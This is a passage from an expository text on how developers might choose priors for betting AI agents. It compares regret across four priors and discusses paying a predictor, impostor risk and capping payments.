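Blume and colleagues score market rules by their worst result over a range of possible truths and beliefs, and a developer could judge priors similarly. The table shows the results of such a test for four priors, measured by each agent's regret after 10,000 rounds. The hedged prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on 0.8 and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over all probabilities.

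| Prior | Event occurs in 80% of rounds | 70% of rounds | 50% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only (Ada) | 0 | 282 | 2,231 |
| 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 (Dora) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 205 |
| Hedged | 0.01 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| All probabilities equally likely (Emil) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

All four agents are equally committed to their priors, but the one with the hedged prior bets as if it had given 99 per cent of its money to Ada and 1 per cent to Emil. If 0.8 is right, the hedge costs at most 1 per cent of the agent's wealth. If 0.8 is badly wrong, the agent keeps at least 1 per cent of what Emil would have had, while Ada loses almost everything. Emil's prior has the best worst case of the four, but a developer who is fairly confident of 0.8 might prefer the hedged one.

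The developer has to add the hedge, because an agent that is certain of 0.8 would reject it. Under that agent's prior, betting any other way lowers the expected growth of its log wealth. The developer would also have to add Easley and colleagues' remedy of switching to a no-regret rule after heavy losses. Dora would refuse it if she could choose, because she is certain that the true probability is on her list.

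A broad prior protects an agent in a betting market because each outcome changes which histories are still relevant to the next bet. The predictor's deal lacks this protection because Uma still gives heads the weight it had before the toss, however many rounds have passed since the coin landed tails. She pays if her prior probability for heads was above about 0.34. Suppose it was 0.5, but her developer believes the coin was biased and the true probability was 0.1. By the developer's estimate, the policy of paying lowers expected log wealth by about 0.007 a round. If Uma's prior gives probability 1 to the coin having been fair, nothing she observes will make her stop paying.

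Impostors could also exploit Uma. Someone might pose as the predictor, claim that the coin landed tails and collect payments without intending to reward anyone. If impostors always claim tails and Uma cannot identify them, her policy is worthwhile only if the prior probability that the predictor is honest exceeds about two-thirds.

A developer could limit the damage by capping the number of payments. Suppose the predictor adds 2 per cent only for as many rounds as the agent would pay. An agent that would stop after 69 payments loses half its wealth after tails and almost quadruples it after heads. Under Uma's prior, the cap is a mistake because each further round would add 0.0049 to her expected log wealth. For a developer who doubts that prior, the cap works like a borrowing limit on a mistaken trader.
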